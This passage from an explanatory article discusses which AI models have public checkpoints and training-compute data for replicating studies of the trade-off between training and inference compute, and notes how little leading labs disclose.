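A proper replication needs several comparable models with known training compute, and control over how much inference each one uses. Pythia, TinyLlama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models all have public checkpoints from throughout training, so anyone with modest hardware can run the checkpoint experiment on them.

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights, sizes and training token counts of many models, which is enough to estimate training compute as 6ND and compare finished models. Meta has done the same for Llama 3, but Amer and colleagues could not test its largest models because Meta hasn't released intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can run the gpt-oss models, but the figure for their training compute is Epoch AI's estimate.

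The leading American companies disclose much less. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's chart with one for Anthropic. His chart also plots loss against time rather than compute. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. A developer could settle much of the uncertainty by giving several checkpoints of one strong model the same reasoning training and testing each at several token budgets. The companies best placed to run this experiment have not published one, and the small models with the fullest public records are too weak to gain much from long reasoning.
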